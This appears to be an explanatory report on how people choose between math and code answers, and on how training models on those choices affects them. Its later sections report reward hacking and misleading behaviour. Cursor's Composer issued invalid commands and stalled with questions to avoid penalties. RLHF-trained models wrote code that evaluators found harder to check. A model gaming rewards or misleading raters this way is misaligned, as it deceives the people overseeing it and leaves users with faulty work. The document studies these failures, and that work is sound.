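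Even a perfect correctness check could have a low AUC if most answers are correct. Suppose 95% of accepted answers and 85% of the others are correct. In most comparisons both answers pass the check, which counts as half a success, so the AUC is 0.5 + (0.95 − 0.85)/2 = 0.55, even though an unaccepted answer is three times as likely to be wrong as an accepted one. A low AUC is therefore weak evidence of how an asker would choose between a correct answer and a wrong one, which is what the 74% on Arena measures.

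The researchers' main results combine all the programs, then add the described criteria, and finally train a model directly on the text:

| Choice on Math Stack Exchange | Programs | Programs and described criteria | Model trained on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asker accepts an answer | .591 | .632 | .644 |
| User awards a bounty | .691 | .714 | .733 |
| Readers vote for an answer | .575 | .611 | .654 |

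(A bounty is a reward in reputation points that a user offers for a good answer. Some figures come from different test samples, so small differences within a row mean little.)

For predicting which answer the asker accepts, the advantage of the described criteria shrinks to about four points here, and the model trained on the text adds little more. It may still have learned something that the criteria miss. When the best model with access to the text and the one limited to programs and criteria favored different answers to the same question, the asker chose the first model's answer about 1.4 times as often as the second's.

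Longer answers had almost no advantage. Among 411,604 pairs of answers to the same question, the longer answer had the higher vote score 52.9% of the time, while the answer posted first had the higher score 67.3% of the time. Early answers have more time to collect votes, so the advantage of posting first reflects how the site works more than what readers like. Arena avoids this problem by showing both answers together.

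### Good writing as a clue to a right answer

In the same project, Spangher and colleagues found evidence that presentation and correctness often go together in solutions written by people. They collected posts from Art of Problem Solving, a forum for competition math, and used an AI model to label whether each post took the same approach as a reference solution, so the labels don't record anyone's preference. Text statistics alone predicted the label with an AUC of .706. Adding a check of the final answer against the official key did not improve the prediction, although the check was informative by itself (AUC .649). They concluded that the way a solution is written already shows whether it is right.

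Restricting the analysis to solutions with a verified correct answer lowered the AUC for text statistics from .706 to .560. Much of their earlier predictive power came from differences between full, correct solutions and fragments, comments or wrong answers. A reader on this forum who trusted a fully written-out solution would therefore often have been right.

An AI model can write out a wrong solution as fully as a correct one, so the amount of detail may not indicate whether its solution is correct. On hard problems, the solutions that look simplest may even be the least trustworthy. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 recent models on 382 competition problems. AI judges rated how much calculation each proof needed and how easy it was to follow. To measure conciseness, the researchers had a model cut each proof as far as it could without changing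 the argument, then compared the word counts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as their shortened versions.

The researchers first compared only correct, complete proofs. When they repeated the comparison with wrong and incomplete proofs included, the less accurate models mostly rose in the ratings and the five most accurate mostly fell. Failed attempts often consisted of broad, high-level arguments that looked concise and simple because they skipped the hard part. A rater who valued elegance and did not check the steps could easily prefer them.

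Asking for brevity also made models less accurate. A mild instruction to be concise lowered the typical model's rate of correct, complete solutions by 5.5 percentage points, and a stronger one lowered it by 10.9. The worst-affected model lost 31.7 points. Models left out important steps or stated them without proof. Voters therefore have some reason to be suspicious of a very short answer to a hard problem. This applies much less to the notebook problem, which can be solved completely in two lines.

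GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro were among the three most accurate models and also wrote the most concise proofs. Across all the models, however, accuracy correlated only weakly (0.2 to 0.4) with conciseness, ease of calculation, simplicity and variety of methods, so a model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how pleasant its proofs are to read. Petrov and colleagues did not ask readers which proofs they preferred, and they point out that an expert may like a compressed argument that a student could not follow.

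### Correct but unhelpful, wrong but useful

An older study, *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), had people ranging from undergraduates to professors work on university-level proofs with help from InstructGPT, ChatGPT or GPT-4. They did not know which model they were using, and they rated each reply's correctness and helpfulness from 0 to 6. Current models are far stronger, so the study is now mainly useful as evidence of how people judged the replies.

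Ratings of correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.83. People mostly found correct replies helpful and wrong ones unhelpful. But one participant rated a GPT-4 reply 2 for correctness, meaning it had several critical errors, and 4 for helpfulness, because it had the outline of a correct proof and named the theorem the proof needed. Other replies earned full marks for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness, sometimes because they were too wordy.

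Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist who took part in the study, described a kind of wordiness in GPT-4's answers that annoyed him. When asked for a network of eight points, each connected to three others, GPT-4 would list all the points and connections, then go through the points one by one to note that each had three neighbors. To show that the square of a matrix is zero, it would write the matrix twice and then the zero matrix, without showing any of the multiplication. Like the "Check:" line in the €57 notebook answer, these lines look like checking but don't include any work the reader could verify. A less experienced reader might still find them reassuring.

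The 0.83 may exaggerate how closely helpfulness follows correctness, because the same person gave both ratings, and someone who finds a reply helpful may assume it is right. Collins and colleagues found cases where participants who had doubted they could solve a problem alone gave a wrong reply full marks for correctness. Like some of the contractors who judged solutions in 45 seconds, these participants could not tell a wrong answer from a right one, so they were not knowingly choosing helpfulness over correctness.

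### When the judges are mathematicians

Comparative judgement, an established way of marking students' work in education, also relies on people choosing between answers. Teachers or mathematicians compare two students' answers and decide which shows better mathematics. A formula like Bradley–Terry then turns these decisions into a score for each student. The method suits open questions, such as "explain what a fraction is", for which a detailed marking scheme is hard to write.

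Spangher and colleagues cite research suggesting that mathematicians tend to agree about which proofs are beautiful but disagree when they rate each proof by itself. Comparison might therefore work better than scoring. Arena's designers chose pairwise votes for a similar reason.

How reliably a comparison identifies the better mathematical answer depends on who is judging. A teacher comparing two explanations of fractions already understands fractions, and can notice a misconception even when the handwriting is neat. Arena's visitors also compare two answers, but many of them ask because they don't know the answer. Even expert judges can share a bias, for example toward fluent writing, and correctness is harder to check independently for an open explanation than for a problem with a numerical answer.

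## Which code answers people choose

People who ask Arena for code seldom supply tests, so the evidence about how people choose between code answers comes mostly from small studies in which researchers themselves judged the answers, and from comparisons of models' overall scores.

### ChatGPT against Stack Overflow

In two early studies, programmers chose between an answer by ChatGPT and one from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Both used GPT-3.5, which powered the free version of ChatGPT in 2023. Current models are far better at programming, so the error rates are out of date, but the programmers' choices are still informative.

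Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. They then showed 12 programmers, 11 of them students, up to eight of the questions, each with ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human answer in the same fonts and code formatting. Each participant had 20 minutes in total and could search the web and run code, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They completed about five questions each, which produced 56 comparisons.

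Participants preferred the human answer over ChatGPT's 65.18% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77.27% were incorrect. Participants failed to recognize incorrect answers 39.34% of the time, yet 10 of the 12 participants named correctness as the main factor in their choices.

ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so if participants had picked its answers at random, about 62.5% of their picks would have been wrong. The observed 77.27% is about 15 points higher, but it seems to come from only 22 choices, 17 of them wrong, so the difference could easily be chance.

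These choices may be consistent with what participants said about correctness, since a programmer can sincerely put correctness first and still choose a wrong answer that looks correct. If the 56 comparisons had the same mix of right and wrong ChatGPT answers as the eight questions, participants chose ChatGPT's answer in about 43% of the pairs where it was wrong. They missed the error in 39% of cases, so missed errors could explain nearly all the wrong choices, provided that almost everyone who missed an error preferred ChatGPT's answer. Seven participants said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and easy-to-read solutions had made them believe wrong answers.

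The calculation can't rule out that some participants noticed an error and preferred the answer anyway. Participants also correctly guessed which answer was ChatGPT's 80.75% of the time, so their opinion of ChatGPT may have influenced their choices.

This study counted an answer as incorrect if it contained any factual, conceptual, coding or terminology error, such as labeling Python code as Perl. Only 28% of the incorrect answers in the larger set of 517 had an error in the code itself. Choosing an answer with a working program and one false sentence is a smaller mistake than choosing a program that fails.

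*An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (Kabir, Hassan and colleagues, 2023), by a separate team, reports the opposite result. Thirty Java developers each compared ten pairs of answers and preferred ChatGPT's answer in 203 of the 300 comparisons (68%). They also marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure, and chose which answer was more readable and which was more informative.

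| Developers' rating | Correlation with preferring ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answer is more informative | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT's answer is more readable | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT's answer is correct | 0.26 |
| Stack Overflow's answer is correct | −0.27 |

A further test found no significant effect of the difference in correctness between the two answers. The researchers suggest that this may be because most answers were correct or differed little in correctness. By majority vote, the developers judged 30 of the 32 ChatGPT answers correct and one incorrect, and 25 of the 32 Stack Overflow answers correct and none incorrect.

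Arithmetic supports that explanation. Suppose a developer always picks the correct answer in a split pair and flips a coin in a matched pair. If one pair in ten is split, the correlation between correctness and choice is √0.1, or about 0.32, even though the developer never picks a wrong answer over a correct one. A correlation of 0.26 is therefore weak evidence about how much the developers cared about correctness.

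The questionnaire's design also made readability ratings more likely than correctness ratings to match preferences. Developers compared the two answers directly on readability, informativeness and overall preference, but rated the correctness of each answer separately on a three-step scale. Their readability and informativeness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, which could mean that many developers formed one overall impression and used it for every question.

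The correctness labels were also opinions, since the developers had no test results. When the same researchers asked ChatGPT to modify 48 real Java files, it succeeded on only 22, and some of its failures came from overlooking unusual inputs. Those tasks were harder than answering a question, but the results suggest that some of the answers the developers called correct would have failed in use.

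Comparing the two studies may reveal more about the role of correctness than either study does alone. Programmers chose the human answer about two-thirds of the time in the study where ChatGPT was mostly wrong, and ChatGPT's answer about two-thirds of the time in the one where it was mostly right. But the studies differed in other ways. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues chose to include obscure and recent questions, while the Java study used questions that open-source projects had cited. Some of the human answers in the Java study were also unappealing. For example, the top-voted answer about reading the Windows registry included 386 lines of code copied from another project, with no explanation of how they worked.

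### Comments on code that works

Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts*, used only working code to avoid differences in correctness. They built imitation Stack Overflow pages for three Python questions, such as how to write a guessing game. Each page had three answers whose programs gave the same or very similar results. One program had no comments, one had short comments at the ends of lines (inline comments), and one had longer comments on separate lines (block comments). The researchers varied which program got which kind of comment so that people's preference for a particular program could not distort the comparison.

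The 91 participants rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 7. The researchers counted anyone with at least two years of programming experience as an expert, which made 61 experts and 30 novices.

| Comments | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.39 | 4.07 |
| Inline | 5.10 | 4.70 |
| Block | 5.48 | 5.60 |

Block comments raised the average rating by 1.1 points among experts and 1.5 among novices. Neither an answer's position on the page nor its apparent vote count made a significant difference.

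Block comments may have done better because they contained more information. One explained that a module called `random` would choose the winning number, which is useful to someone who has never seen that module. The participants rated helpfulness but didn't have to show that they understood the code, so the experiment doesn't show whether the comments helped them understand it.

Alarcon and colleagues found no such benefit when experienced programmers reviewed repairs to C programs. This may be because people go to Stack Overflow to learn how to do something, so they want an explanation as well as code, while a reviewer deciding whether to accept a repair mainly wants to know whether it works.

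All the programs worked, so these ratings can show how much people value comments but not how many comments would make up for a bug. That question arises with `second_largest`, where the commented version is the faulty one.

### Scores for whole models

In *SWE-IF* (2026, first released in October 2025), Zhong, Zhou and colleagues studied what people want from code by comparing models instead of individual answers. They tested 31 models on 1,140 everyday programming tasks and 1,055 contest problems, and measured the share of each model's programs that passed their unit tests. They then added instructions that should not affect what a program does, such as keeping lines under 79 characters, limiting the number of branches in a function, or documenting the code in a particular format. They checked automatically whether the model had followed these instructions.

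They compared both results with the models' ratings on Arena's coding leaderboard, which draws on more than 800,000 votes. These ratings already included style control, though the conclusions were the same without it. To see which mix of the two results matched the ratings best, they calculated a combined score for each model:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \times \text{instructions obeyed} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{tests passed}$$

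On everyday tasks, the best value of α was 0.4 by Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points come to a straight line. It was 0.7 by Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the models. By both measures, the mix matched the ratings clearly better than either result alone. The best mixes for contest problems were similar.

The 40% and 70% figures don't establish how much weight voters give to instructions, partly because both come from the same votes and models. One model had no Arena rating, which left only 30 for everyday tasks, so a few changes in rank could alter the Spearman result.

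A mix of the two test scores can also predict Arena ratings better than either score alone even if no voter cares about instructions. Suppose a single underlying ability determines each model's Arena rating, and both scores measure that ability with some random error. Averaging the scores cancels out part of the error. If each score alone has a correlation of 0.82 with the ratings and their errors are unrelated and equally large, the average has a correlation of 0.90. If one score is less noisy, the best mix gives it more weight. An α of 0.7 could therefore mean only that the instruction score measures ability more precisely.

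Averages across models also hide differences between voters. Suppose model X passes the tests on 80% of prompts and follows the instructions on 60%, while model Y does the reverse. X and Y will split the votes evenly if every voter cares equally about both qualities. They will also split them evenly if half the voters care only whether the program works and the other half only whether it follows the instructions. The leaderboard would be the same in both cases, even though in the second case half the voters would never choose a broken program over a working one, and the other half would do so whenever it followed the instructions better.

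To estimate how a rater weighs correctness against style, researchers need votes on pairs of programs where they know which one passes its tests and which one follows the instructions. They also need to know whether the rater noticed any failures, and a model's average score includes none of this information.

The instruction results may still reflect something voters care about. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers with a `for` loop. A recursive function returns the right numbers and passes the tests, but it isn't what the user asked for. Few Arena visitors ask for 79-character lines, but a model that follows such an instruction probably also follows more ordinary ones.

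### How the task changes the weights

Zhong and colleagues also compared the instruction score and the test score separately with the order of the Arena ratings. The instruction score matched it better for everyday tasks, by more than 0.1, while the test score matched it better for contest problems. They concluded that users value correctness most in competitive programming and care more about whether code follows instructions in day-to-day work.

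That conclusion is plausible, but the data doesn't establish it. Both comparisons used the same Arena ratings and changed only the tests given to the models, so neither compared votes on contest problems with votes on everyday tasks. The contest tests may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. Among seven leading models, pass rates ranged from 64% to 85% on contest problems but from 46% to 52% on everyday tasks. GPT-5 had the lowest everyday pass rate of the seven, although its Arena rating was the third highest.

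Votes from BigCodeArena, where people can run both programs before voting, offer a more direct comparison between kinds of task. Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026), in *CriterAlign*, used them to help an AI model predict which of two programs a person had preferred. They set aside a fifth of the votes and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarize how human choices differed from the AI's predictions in each category. According to the summary:

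- For web pages, people give priority to how the page looks and responds.
- For games, they look at how the game plays as well as its appearance.
- For problem solving and scientific computing, they put correctness and efficiency ahead of tidy code.

These descriptions were written by an AI model and are not measured weights. The voters gave no reasons for their choices, so another AI step guessed the reasons from the votes. The descriptions seem to contain some information, because they helped predict votes that weren't used to write them. On 3,785 such votes, the full method was right 66.3% of the time with the category descriptions and 64.9% of the time when the researchers left them blank. This small improvement doesn't show which descriptions were accurate.

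An analyst can easily think a vote is about style when it is about correctness, as one of the researchers' examples shows. A user asked for a C++ program that prints Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell in a row turns on or off depending on three cells in the row above. One program printed plain `#` signs, and the other printed colored X's. The AI judge originally chose the plain program because it was simpler. With the new method, it chose the colored one, which the researchers attribute to the clearer display, consistent treatment of the edges and stable layout.

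They do not mention that the plain program, as printed in the paper, doesn't follow Rule 30. It gives the wrong result for three of the eight possible combinations of cells. Starting from a single live cell, it draws a diagonal line instead of Rule 30's spreading triangle. A person who ran both programs could see that the patterns differed, and someone who knew Rule 30 could tell which was right. If that person voted for the colored program, an analyst who looked only at the stated reasons might well record a preference for color.

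Correctness and presentation are harder to separate in web pages. If a user asks for a cheerful page for a child's birthday party, a gray page with a working form meets only part of the request. That voters care about the appearance of web pages doesn't mean they would accept a sorting program that looks good but gives wrong results.

Researchers' instructions can also change how much weight people give to correctness and presentation. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,857 comparisons of code answers from people with work experience in software engineering. Their guidelines defined correctness and completeness as one quality to rate and clarity as another. For code, they also told annotators to assess whether the answer had enough comments to be readable and followed an established coding style. Annotators who marked down an uncommented function were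 therefore following instructions, whereas for Arena visitors this was a matter of personal taste.

Each annotator also explained the choice in 10 to 50 words. These explanations show what annotators had in mind, but an annotator who missed a bug can still sincerely call an answer "more accurate". To check the explanations, researchers would need test results for the same programs.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal et al., 2026, cited in Li, Cvejić et al.) found that people and AI judges can systematically weigh the same qualities of code differently. An AI judge's preferences are therefore a poor substitute for evidence about what developers want.

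### When readability is part of quality

Readable code has practical value because people usually have to change a program after they first use it. Kabir, Hassan and colleagues cite an estimate that maintenance can account for up to 90% of the cost of developing software. If two functions are both correct, a developer has good reason to choose the one that colleagues will understand later. Researchers would lose useful information if they treated every such vote as a bias.

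The choice is harder when the readable function is wrong. It then depends on how the developer plans to use the code and whether they know about the error. If the comments in `second_largest` would save a developer five minutes and a missed bug would take two hours to find, the commented version is worth the risk only when the chance of the bug causing trouble is below 5/120, or about 4%. That might be true of a script that someone runs once on a list they can see. It is unlikely to be true of a script for exam scores, where two students often tie for first place.

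A developer who knows about the bug can fix the commented version by adding the line `numbers = set(numbers)` before the length check, which makes the function both correct and easy to read. That developer could reasonably prefer the faulty function as a starting point. That reason doesn't apply to a developer who never notices the bug and uses the function unchanged.

Readability can count as a strength of a faulty answer if the rater would still choose that answer after seeing it fail on [7, 7, 3]. If seeing the failure would change the rater's choice, the original vote was a mistake about correctness.

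A false comment, like the first line of the commented version, makes the function look more helpful but leaves the next programmer worse off. Automatic style checks don't catch false comments. The documentation rule in *SWE-IF*, for example, only checks whether a description is present and properly formatted.

People's judgments of readability are not fully reliable either. A high rating may mean only that the code looked familiar or well organized, as with Schröppel's structured math solutions.

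Asking for better style can also make code less correct. When Zhong and colleagues added five style and documentation instructions to everyday tasks, the models' pass rates fell by about 6% of their original level on average. When they introduced the instructions one at a time over a conversation, pass rates fell by about 9%. Users who have to maintain the code may accept a slightly higher risk of failure for better style, especially if they have good tests to catch the mistakes, but those who only need the output benefit little.

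A better measure of readability would be how well people can work with the code. Researchers could give one group of programmers a function with comments and another group the same function without them, then ask both to add a feature or find a planted bug. If the first group finished sooner or made fewer mistakes, the higher ratings for commented code would be justified. Repeating the experiment with a false comment would show how much harm it does.

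## What happens when models are trained on these judgments

RLHF relies on a reward model trained to predict raters' choices. If raters miss the error in a wrong answer, the reward model can score that answer as high as a correct one, and training then makes both kinds of answer more common.

### How hidden errors survive training

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at some hard problems. Of these, 40 are correct, 20 contain an error that raters miss, and 40 contain an error that raters notice. Raters approve the first 60. Training on their approval eliminates the 40 answers they reject, but not the 20 hidden errors:

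| Answers out of 100 | Before training | After, if hidden errors score the same as correct answers | After, if hidden errors score slightly higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 67 | 40 |
| Wrong, raters miss the error | 20 | 33 | 60 |
| Wrong, raters notice the error | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total that raters approve | 60 | 100 | 100 |

If raters score hidden errors the same as correct answers, the model becomes more accurate, but raters no longer catch any of its mistakes. If they score hidden errors slightly higher, perhaps because those answers sound more assertive, the model ends up no more accurate than before training, even though raters approve all its answers.

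A slightly higher score can matter this much because training magnifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyzes an idealized form of RLHF, in which the probability of an answer *y* changes from π₀(*y*) to

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here *r* is the reward, and a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting behavior. The last column of the table uses β = 0.1 and rewards of 0 for rejected answers, 1 for correct ones and 1.11 for hidden errors. The extra 0.11 roughly triples the ratio of hidden errors to correct answers, because e^(0.11/0.1) is about 3.

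*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear to the raters' preferences, not to a badly trained reward model. The same reasoning applies to errors that raters miss. More votes from the same raters would only train the reward model to reproduce those oversights more precisely.

### An experiment with hurried evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025). In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote Python programs for APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each.

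For each task, people judged answers that the models gave to 250 questions before and after reinforcement learning. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each reading answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Correct verdicts earned them more money.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about similar answers and the other on Arena votes. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. Two easy tests could miss the bug in the commented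 `second_largest`, and the program would then earn the full reward.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

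The models barely improved at either task. The paper's abstract reports that false positives rose by 24.1% in reading and 18.3% in programming. These are percentage points, and the relative increases are 59% and 62%. The figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

The students put at least as much effort into judging the later programs as the earlier ones. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds, versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but nine of the ten made more mistakes. With so few students, this result is only just statistically significant.

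The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one case, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, and its error was easy to spot in a short, clearly named function. Bugs in the later programs were hard to find because the code was hard to follow, not because of a reassuring explanation like the one in the commented `second_largest`. Kirchner and colleagues' math solutions also became harder to read, but their model did solve more problems.

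Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, using all the APPS tests for programming. Accuracy improved, and false positives rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the increase in false positives.

### The rebuttal

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?* (ICLR 2026) that bugs may explain much of this result. In the original code, they found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so the models could not check an argument against it.

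The code also shortened the passages it gave the model in training. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model trained on such passages can learn little except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

In the programming task, the code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (words or parts of words). This limit may have encouraged dense code, which could be another reason the programs became harder to read.

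Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the reward model trained on Arena votes. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to 50% in the original experiment.

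They attributed the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing information. But when they withheld the information again and kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance and the pattern did not return, so the change of model or prompts must also have mattered. The original fall in accuracy was only about two points, and a model whose accuracy stays near chance can still become more persuasive.

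The experiment shows that training on a reward model built from votes can make a model more accurate. It did not repeat the human study, so it does not show whether people would catch the model's remaining mistakes. In the example with 100 attempts, accuracy rose from 40 to 67 percent, but all the remaining errors were ones that raters miss.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they used flawed reward models deliberately, because human evaluators also have limited information in practice. This reply is only partly convincing. The evaluators in the study didn't have time to check the whole passage, but they could look at it, and their lack of time doesn't justify withholding the passage from the model that has to answer the question.

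Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions, but they doubt that the experiment shows how often it happens with paid raters. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased both user satisfaction and misleading language, such as unverified claims, although the prompts were not about math or code.

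The bugs make the reading results poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. They weaken the programming result less, since most of the problem descriptions were complete, but nobody has rerun that experiment with the bugs fixed. It also used no preference votes in training. It suggests that a model trained to pass a few easy tests can get better at passing the tests people write without getting better at programming.

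### Learning from what programmers keep

Companies can also train models on what users do with the models' code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, a programming-tool company, turns users' reactions into rewards for its model Composer. The company can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison with the existing model, the share of edits that users kept rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

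The model also learned ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples containing an invalid command, and the model began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after discovering each behavior.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark because they are trying to get work done. That is probably true when a program crashes immediately. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a function that fails only on lists like [7, 7, 3] could easily go unnoticed for that long. The user would keep the edit, and the model would be rewarded for it.

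### Replacing raters with automatic checks

If a program scores answers by comparing the final result with a key, tidy headings can't raise the score. Developers call training on such scores reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to train reasoning models after their initial training on text.

DeepSeek-AI's influential *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) rewarded correct final answers in math, passing tests in code, and following a simple required format. It avoided learned reward models for these tasks because the company had found that large-scale training exploits their flaws. The first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 math competition.

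DeepSeek still used preferences for general requests, but they came from another AI model instead of human raters. The company matched the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers to reduce the bias toward long ones. It used the reward based on these preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because using it for more steps could lead the model to exploit it.

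More recent models follow a similar approach. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that every prompt used in reinforcement learning had a programmatic check, so the developers did not need a reward model. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an all-or-nothing reward for math answers and a reward for code equal to the share of tests passed. With partial credit, a program with a rare bug that fails one test in twenty still earns 95% of the reward.

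Preference training remains useful where no such check exists. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever they can, but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

### What automatic checks leave unrewarded

A reward based only on the final answer ignores how the model got there. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) points out that such a reward can encourage shortcuts and pattern-matching. For example, a notebook solution that reaches the correct answer, €58, by faulty steps earns the full reward. Developers can also reward each correct step, but they need a reliable way to judge the steps.

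The check also doesn't reward clear writing. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. In the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly less accurate.

For code, the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that existing evaluations mostly measure whether programs work, but developers also care about readability, speed, cost and how the assistant behaves. Cursor therefore rewards correctness, short code and good engineering practice, and adds further rewards for coding style and communication. It still had to watch for odd habits in the model, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments.

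Models can also exploit tests. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor removed features from working software and rewarded the model for rebuilding them so that the tests passed. Cursor reports that creating such tasks at scale led to unexpected reward hacking, in which the model found ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended.

An AI judge can cover more qualities by checking an answer against a list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) finds that training on such judgments can tolerate mistakes by the judge, but does not identify which mistakes do harm. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many answers, but a judge that consistently overlooks errors in confident explanations would keep rewarding those errors, as would a human rater with the same weakness.

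Developers could also show raters only programs that have passed tests. Raters could then favor the clearer code with much less risk of rewarding a faulty program.

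## Using preference votes to rank models

A model can be right more often than its rival and still rank below it on a leaderboard based on preference votes, even when voters usually recognize the correct answer. This can happen because most votes compare two answers that are both right or both wrong.

### How votes can reverse accuracy

Suppose a terse model answers 80% of math questions correctly and a polished model answers 70%, and one model's success on a question has no bearing on the other's. As on Arena, voters choose the correct answer in 74% of split pairs. In matched pairs, they choose the polished answer 60% of the time. Out of 100 votes, the models receive:

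| Who is right | Pairs | Votes for the terse model | Votes for the polished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the terse model | 24 | 17.8 | 6.2 |
| Only the polished model | 14 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Both | 56 | 22.4 | 33.6 |
| Neither | 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Total | 100 | 46.2 | 53.8 |

The terse model gets 46.2% of the votes, which puts it 26 points behind on the usual leaderboard scale. Out of every 100 votes overall, it leads by 4.8 in the split pairs but trails by 12.4 in the matched ones.

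Its share of the votes, *W*, depends on four numbers:

$$W = 0.5 + (c - 0.5)\,d - (m - 0.5)\,M$$

Here *c* is how often the correct answer wins a split pair, *d* is the terse model's lead in accuracy, *m* is how often the polished answer wins a matched pair, and *M* is the share of pairs that are matched. In the example, the lead in accuracy adds 0.24 × 0.10 = 0.024, and the preference for polish subtracts 0.10 × 0.62 = 0.062. The two cancel when the polished answer wins 53.9% of matched pairs, and above that rate the less accurate model ranks first.

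Even if voters chose the correct answer in every split pair, the terse model would get only 48.8% of the votes, which is not enough to correct the ranking. Ties help the terse model a little. In the votes that Jung and colleagues analyzed, 44% of pairs with two correct answers had no winner. If the same share of all matched pairs in the example ended in ties, each counting as half a win for each model, the terse model would get 48.9%.

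The problem grows as models improve:

| Accuracy (terse, polished) | Matched pairs | Votes for the terse model | Order flips when polish wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40% | 50% | 47.4% | 54.8% of matched pairs |
| 80%, 70% | 62% | 46.2% | 53.9% |
| 95%, 90% | 86% | 42.6% | 51.4% |
| 98%, 96% | 94% | 41.1% | 50.5% |

When both models are nearly always right, their accuracy can differ only slightly, and almost every pair is matched. In the last row, the terse model makes half as many mistakes as the other model but gets only 41% of the votes. Real models also tend to fail on the same hard questions, which makes matched pairs more common than assumed here.

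### Adjusting scores for style

Style control estimates how the models would rank if their answers looked alike. The group that started Arena introduced it there in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by adding four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(r_A - r_B) + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4]}}$$

The *z* terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Each difference is divided by the total for the two answers, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020, or 0.02). The results are then put on a common scale so that their weights are comparable.

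One calculation estimates both the models' scores, *r*, and the style weights, γ. If the longer answer wins more often than the models' scores predict, length gets a positive weight, and models that usually write long answers get less credit for their wins.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
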